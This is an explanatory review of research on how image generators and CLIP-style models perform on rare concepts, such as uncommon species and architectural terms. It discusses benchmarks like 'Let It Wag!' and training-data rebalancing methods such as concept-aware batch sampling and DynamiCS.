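*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) starts from a different idea, the "imitation threshold", which is the smallest number of training images a generator needs to produce a recognizable version of a concept. Finding it directly would mean training a series of generators on different numbers of images, at an estimated cost of $10 million for a concept with 100,000 images. The study instead estimates thresholds from existing models, by counting a concept's training images and scoring how well the generator imitates it. Such thresholds are compatible with a steadily rising average score. If the threshold is 50 images for one person and 500 for another, the average over many people will rise smoothly even though each face appears quite suddenly.

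### Newer generators

The generators in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and no later test of a generator on "Let It Wag!" seems to have been published. Newer papers on "rare concepts" may not address the same problem, because they often use the phrase to mean an odd combination of familiar things. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, is about prompts such as "a toad cheerleading".

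The closest tests use species names as prompts. Khurana and colleagues had several generators produce pictures of 156 species from one collection of wildlife photographs and 500 from another, then used classifiers trained on real photographs to identify the species in each picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures identified as the intended species.

| Generator | 156 species | 500 species |
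|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| TaxaAdapter | 59.8 | 62.0 |

The two newer general-purpose generators, both from 2024, are only slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5. TaxaAdapter, Khurana and colleagues' own system, leaves Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and adds a small component trained on species photographs. This component gets its information about each species from BioCLIP, a CLIP model specialized in living things. TaxaAdapter scores about 60%, which shows that the classifier can recognize a well-drawn species, so the grading can't be the main reason for the other generators' low scores.

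These species were not selected for being rare on the web, though, and the low scores may reflect how similar species look as much as how seldom they appear. The same paper includes a closer test of rarity, using 5,000 species with a single photograph each in the second collection. On a BioCLIP measure of how well a picture matches the species name, FLUX.1-dev scored 7.5 for these species, compared with 13.4 for the 500 species in the table. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large fell from 14.3 to 8.5. Species with few photographs in a wildlife collection are probably rare on the web as well, so lower scores would be expected if frequency matters. But BioCLIP may also be less accurate for rare species, and TaxaAdapter's score fell too, from 26.7 to 18.6.

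Sun and colleagues tested FLUX.2-klein, a more recent model, on 10,000 animal species and describe the same kind of failure. When asked for a rare species, general-purpose generators tend to draw a generic fish or insect. Training a small add-on for each species and each group of related species raised the score for fit to the species name from 64.7 to 71.8 for animals in general and from 51.6 to 70.5 for insects. These scores use a different version of the BioCLIP measure and are not comparable with Khurana and colleagues' figures. Sun and colleagues also included GPT-Image-2, a leading commercial generator from OpenAI, but only in side-by-side pictures, without scores.

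Outside biology, *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) tested five commercial systems on 30 prompts about architectural styles, elements and building types, checking four pictures per prompt. All four pictures were correct for 40% of the prompts with DALL-E 3 and for 27% with Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. All four were wrong for 20% of the prompts with Google's Imagen 3 and for 63% with Microsoft's generator. The rarity of a term was correlated with whether all four pictures were correct, and presumably rare terms did worse. The study is small, but it concerns single concepts and suggests that the difficulty extends beyond wildlife and open models.

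### Drawing from references

A generator that draws the wrong bird may be unable to draw the right one, or it may only lack the connection between the bird's name and its appearance. Evidence from reference images favours the second explanation in at least some cases. *ImageRAG* (2025) tested the generators Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX and OmniGen on uncommon concepts from ImageNet, iNaturalist and CUB, one of the bird tests that contributed concepts to the 2024 study. In the published examples, all three drew the wrong animal from the prompt alone. When the system retrieved photographs of the concept and supplied them with the prompt, all three drew it correctly. These are selected examples, like the failures in the 2024 paper.

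In a broader test, Khurana and colleagues used TaxaAdapter to generate images of 51 bird species that were missing from the photographs used to train the add-on. The images scored 20.2 for how well they matched the species name, against 9.6 to 12.2 for the general generators. The higher score may not show generalization to new species, because BioCLIP, which both guides the image generation and scores the results, was probably trained on many of them.

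Some current systems can search the web before they draw, which changes what a test of rare concepts measures. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test from the kinds of requests people make on a commercial image platform, such as the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo or the flag of Bhutan with the correct dragon. They extracted 31,537 people, characters and other things from real requests, and 93.1% of these appeared in only one prompt, so requests have a long tail of rare concepts, as training data does.

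Leading open generators scored 21 to 28 out of 100 on this test, at most half the best commercial system's score. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) found a similar gap on another test of prompts that need outside knowledge. Open models, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0, scored roughly 9 to 15, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 45.0 and Google's Nano Banana Pro 50.4.

Both tests use complicated prompts, and a picture can lose points for a wrong date or a misspelled label, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 2024 results on single concepts. The best current products may not fail on rare things as Stable Diffusion did. But if a system with web search draws an ocarina correctly, that is not evidence that the model learned about ocarinas from a few training examples.

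Search does not fully solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues found that searching for every prompt made a substantial fraction of the pictures worse, because the open generators they tested copied irrelevant details from the search results. They got better pictures by training the search component to look up only what the generator could not be taught.

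## Experiments that change the training data

In 2024 Udandarao and colleagues measured how badly models did on rare concepts and suggested some remedies, but did not try to fix the problem themselves. One suggestion was retrieval augmentation, in which a language model would describe each rare thing so that a CLIP model could match a photograph to a description as well as a name. Another was curriculum learning, in which developers would choose the order of a model's training examples instead of drawing them at random. They also suggested filling the gaps with synthetic pictures, because collecting more of the web would probably still leave some things rare.

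Their results count against training on synthetic pictures, at least with the technology of the time. The image generators they tested often could not draw the rare concepts, so the generated pictures would have been wrong for the concepts a CLIP model needed to learn. The one model in their comparison trained entirely on generated pictures, 30 million of them, scored 9.2% on "Let It Wag!", while the same network trained on 12 million real image-text pairs scored 11.5%.

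In their conference slides, Udandarao and colleagues recommended accepting the web's long tail and looking for better ways to select data and train on it. They also warned that even deliberately balanced datasets have long tails, because some concepts overlap, like "sneaker" and "running shoes", and others appear in the same pictures. Adding pictures of woodpeckers, for example, also adds pictures of trees.

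Two later studies tried to rebalance training, and they appear to be the only training studies so far that report scores on "Let It Wag!".

### Why retraining is better evidence

The 2024 comparison already suggested that balancing the training data helps. MetaCLIP's developers searched captions for 500,000 terms and kept at most 20,000 image-caption pairs for each, which limits the most common concepts. A ViT-B-16 model trained on their 400 million pairs scored 46.5% on the rare concepts, against 39.1% for the same network trained on LAION-400M. But the two groups selected their pairs from the web in different ways, so the higher score may instead come from better captions.

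A controlled experiment avoids this problem. Researchers start from one pool of pairs, train the same network on the same number of examples, and change only how often each pair appears. If accuracy on rare concepts rises, the change in sampling is the likely cause.

### Balancing each batch

CLIP models train on one batch of pairs at a time. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* describes a method that balances the concepts in every batch. Ghosh, Udandarao and Bethge from the 2024 team co-wrote the paper.

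The researchers took 128 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool and tagged the images with RAM++, the tagger from the 2024 study. They kept a tag only if a second model could also locate the thing in the picture, which left 12,253 concepts. At each training step the method draws 20,480 pairs at random and keeps 4,096 of them. It picks these one by one, always taking the pair with the highest score:

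score of a pair = average of [ (*t* − *n*) / *t* + 1 / *F* ] over the concepts in its image

For each concept, *n* is the number of pairs already picked that contain it, *t* is the limit on how many such pairs the batch may hold, and *F* is the number of pairs containing it among the 20,480. A concept that has reached its limit contributes zero.

Suppose the limit for "person" is 40, the batch already has 30 pictures of people, and 4,000 of the drawn pairs show a person. "Person" is then worth 10/40 + 1/4,000, or about 0.25. If "newt" appears in two of the drawn pairs and neither has been picked yet, it is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. A photograph of a person holding a newt gets the average of the two, about 0.88. A batch built this way covers, on average, 1.5 times as many concepts as a random one.

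The researchers compared balanced sampling with random sampling for two models. They tested each combination with the original web captions and with captions rewritten by a vision-language model. Every model saw 128 million examples. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model and captions | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, balanced | "Let It Wag!", random | "Let It Wag!", balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
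| CLIP ViT-B-32, original | 17.3 | 21.9 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B-32, rewritten | 21.7 | 26.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16, original | 17.2 | 24.1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16, rewritten | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Accuracy on the rare concepts rose in all four comparisons, and in four more that used a smaller and a larger network. Repeating the first comparison with three random seeds gave almost identical results, so the gain was not due to chance.

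But ImageNet accuracy rose by more points every time, so the ImageNet gap widened, in the first row from 12.2 to 14.4 points. Differences in points can mislead when one score is close to zero. In relative terms, accuracy in that row rose by almost half on the rare concepts and by about a quarter on ImageNet. In five of the eight comparisons, however, ImageNet gained more in relative terms too. Balanced batches seem to improve training in general, with no special benefit for rare concepts.

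The tagging may be part of the reason. The list of possible tags included the 4,029 concepts of the 2024 study, but the researchers say their strict checks left extremely rare concepts underrepresented. The method can't favour an image of a Kentucky Warbler that is tagged only "bird".

Balanced sampling also repeats data. It discards four-fifths of the pairs it draws, so it passes through the pool five times and can show the model the same pair up to five times, while random sampling shows each pair once. To test whether this repetition mattered, the researchers used a MetaCLIP-style limit to select a fixed set of 25.6 million pairs and trained a CLIP model on it five times. The model scored 5.3% on the rare concepts, barely more than with random sampling, so repetition alone does not explain the gain from balanced sampling.

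Filtering the data was a simpler change and helped the rare concepts more. The researchers kept only the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best according to one of OpenAI's CLIP models. With random sampling, the ViT-B-32 model then scored 10.7% on "Let It Wag!", about double its score on unfiltered data, and balancing added another two points. The 2024 slides had included the question of whether "quality filtering" is always better. In this experiment, mismatched captions seem to have held the model back more than imbalance did. But the filter also brought in outside knowledge, because OpenAI had trained its model on its own set of 400 million pairs.

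The study also tested GRIT-VLP, an older method that fills batches with similar examples so that the model gets more practice at telling them apart. The method does not use concept frequency, yet it raised the CLIP model's score on the rare concepts from 5.1% to 6.3% and barely changed its ImageNet score. This is consistent with lookalike classes causing part of the difficulty, but the evidence is weak because the method did not help the SigLIP model.

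All these models had little training by current standards. They saw 128 million examples each, while OpenAI's original CLIP models saw 12.8 billion. The researchers also took a ViT-B-32 model trained with random sampling and trained it on another 128 million examples. It reached 7.9% on "Let It Wag!" when the added training used random sampling and 8.9% when it used balanced sampling. Training for twice as long therefore helped rare concepts slightly more than balancing had in the shorter run. In a run of 1.28 billion examples, balanced sampling at first needed about a third as much training as random sampling to reach the same ImageNet accuracy, but its lead shrank a little as pairs repeated. The published curves for that run do not include "Let It Wag!".

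### Sampling small clusters more often

Liang and colleagues got larger gains with a method called DynamiCS, which doesn't need concept names. It uses DINOv2 to turn every training image into a vector, groups the vectors into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures, and merges clusters that are nearly the same. One cluster might be mostly sea views and another mostly tennis. In DataComp, some clusters have more than a million images and others fewer than a thousand. The method then sets how many images to draw from each cluster:

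images drawn from cluster *i* = *T* × *c*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ^α

Here *c*ᵢ is the number of images in cluster *i*, *T* is the total number to draw in one pass, and the sum runs over all clusters. In the main experiments, *T* is half the size of the dataset.

The exponent α controls how much a cluster's size affects how often the method draws from it. If one cluster has 1,000,000 images and another has 1,000, then at α = 1 the method draws from them in their natural ratio of 1,000 to 1, which amounts to random sampling, and at α = 0 it draws equally from both. At α = 0.2, the value Liang and colleagues chose, the ratio is 1,000^0.2, or about 4 to 1, so each image in the small cluster is drawn about 250 times as often as each image in the large one.

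Liang and colleagues chose α by training a series of small models on DataComp:

| α | ImageNet (%) | "Let It Wag!" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 20.2 |
| 0.4 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| 0.6 | 36.9 | 17.5 |
| 0.8 | 36.4 | 15.6 |
| 1 | 33.8 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 19.4 | 5.1 |

Accuracy on the rare concepts rises steadily as α falls from 2 to 0.2, which is good evidence that the sampling causes the change. Liang and colleagues' claim that a moderate α is better than making all clusters equal is less certain, because the difference on "Let It Wag!" between α = 0.2 and α = 0 is only 0.7 points, and changing the number of clusters alone moved the score by up to 1.2.

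They support the argument with *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, which found that CLIP copes with imbalance better than conventional classifiers do. The reason seems to be that a conventional classifier compares every image with all the classes, while a CLIP model compares it only with the captions in its batch. In a batch of 1,024 pairs from a captioned version of ImageNet, only about 600 of the 1,000 classes appear, so rare classes compete less with common ones. When the researchers gave a conventional classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. But with the amount of data held constant, the extreme imbalance of web data still made CLIP models more biased, which leaves some bias for rebalancing to correct.

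For their larger experiments, Liang and colleagues trained ViT-B-16 models on LAION-400M and on DataComp-DFN, a filtered part of DataComp. Within each dataset, the models in the table below processed the same number of images during training.

| Training data | Sampling | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Fixed random half | 59.8 | 31.9 | 27.9 |
| LAION-400M | DynamiCS | 65.0 | 42.1 | 22.9 |
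| DataComp-DFN | Fixed random half | 64.5 | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| DataComp-DFN | New random half each pass | 66.2 | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| DataComp-DFN | DynamiCS | 69.2 | 46.5 | 22.7 |

The fixed random half is a slightly unfair baseline because DynamiCS reselects images on every pass, so the model sees more distinct images. DynamiCS still scored 10.3 points higher on the rare concepts and 3.0 higher on ImageNet than a random half redrawn on every pass (fourth row).

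The gap narrowed with DynamiCS, whereas balanced batches had widened it. The amount of training probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the gap also narrowed slightly in the small runs used to choose α. DynamiCS may be a stronger intervention, because it can favour one image over another by a factor of hundreds, while balanced batches could show a pair at most five times as often as random sampling did.

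Results within ImageNet also link the gain to frequency. Liang and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes by how often their names appear in LAION-400M captions. On the rare classes, DynamiCS beat a model trained on randomly sampled data that had seen twice as many images, and it lost very little on the common ones. Because both groups of classes come from one test, differences between ImageNet and "Let It Wag!" can't explain this result.

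The method also takes less computing time. After a longer run on LAION-400M, DynamiCS scored 67.5% on ImageNet and 45.5% on "Let It Wag!". OpenCLIP, a standard model trained on the same dataset, scored 67.1% and 39.1% and used about 36 times as much computing time. Most of the saving comes from training on fewer images at lower resolution.

### New captions for the same pictures

Rewriting captions can change what a model learns about rare things without changing how often they appear in the training data. In the experiments on CLIP's robustness, more descriptive captions for the same photographs raised overall accuracy and made accuracy depend less on how common a class was.

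LaCLIP's lead of about nine points over OpenCLIP on "Let It Wag!" fits this finding. Both models saw 12.8 billion examples from LAION-400M. Wei, Wang and colleagues note in *HQ-CLIP* (2025) that LaCLIP's language model rewrote the captions without seeing the pictures, so it could not have added details from them. However, separate teams trained the two models, and other differences in training may account for some of the nine points.

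Models trained on new captions can also be less accurate on rare concepts, as HQ-CLIP was. Liang and colleagues compared it with their own reproduction of a DFN model, trained on the same filtered dataset with the original captions. HQ-CLIP scored higher on ImageNet (70.6% to 68.7%) but lower on "Let It Wag!" (38.2% to 42.4%). It had processed more than twice as many images during training, all at full resolution, so too little training is unlikely to explain the lower score.

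Machine-written captions may leave out rare names, but HQ-CLIP's captioning model was given the original caption along with the image, and Wei and colleagues also kept original captions in the training mix. Names could still have been lost later. The new descriptions were often too long for CLIP's text network, so the researchers split them up and used one random piece each time, and a piece describing the branch a bird sits on might not name the bird. HQ-CLIP was also trained on two extra tasks, rejecting deliberately wrong descriptions and predicting short tags, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the captions.

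The batch-balancing study is a cleaner test, because it changed the captions and kept the rest of the training the same. Its captioning model had also received the original captions, along with the tags. With random sampling, rewritten captions raised the SigLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 11.6 points but its accuracy on the rare concepts by only 1.4. For the CLIP model with balanced batches, they lowered accuracy on the rare concepts from 7.5% to 7.1%. Better captions clearly help with common things but don't reliably help with rare ones.

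### What more exposure changes

DynamiCS adds no new images, so its gains mean that the existing data held more information about rare concepts than ordinary training extracted. Some of the low scores in 2024 must therefore have come from how rarely training used the relevant images, and not only from how few of those images exist.

It is harder to say how much of the gain is specific to rare concepts. With DataComp-DFN as the training data, DynamiCS scored 65.2% on CUB, a test of 200 bird species, compared with 50.7% for a fixed random half of the data. On a test of 102 kinds of flower, the scores were 75.9% and 70.6%. Birds and plants make up a good part of "Let It Wag!", and pictures of them may lie mostly in smaller clusters whether or not the species is rare. The clusters group pictures that look alike, so a single cluster could hold both rare and common warblers. Separate scores for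 the birds, aircraft and household objects on the list would help show whether the method improves recognition of rare things or mainly of wildlife.

Accuracy on car models fell from 83.7% to 74.7% in the same comparison. The web has many photographs of cars, so these probably lie in large clusters, which DynamiCS samples less. If so, reducing exposure lowered accuracy, which is further evidence that exposure matters. The drop also shows a drawback of rebalancing that doesn't appear in the ImageNet or "Let It Wag!" results. Accuracy on aircraft variants rose only from 10.1% to 14.2%, and more exposure may not help much when captions use "plane" instead of the variant's name.

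Neither rebalancing study changed the frequency of one concept while leaving the others alone. Researchers could remove most of the images of Kentucky Warblers from a training set, retrain the model, and measure how far accuracy falls on that bird and on similar ones.

Longer training with DynamiCS continued to help, but by less each time. On DataComp-DFN, doubling the main stage of training raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 46.5% to 50.2%, and a second doubling raised it to 52.0%. That last model scored 72.6% on ImageNet, more than 20 points higher than on "Let It Wag!"
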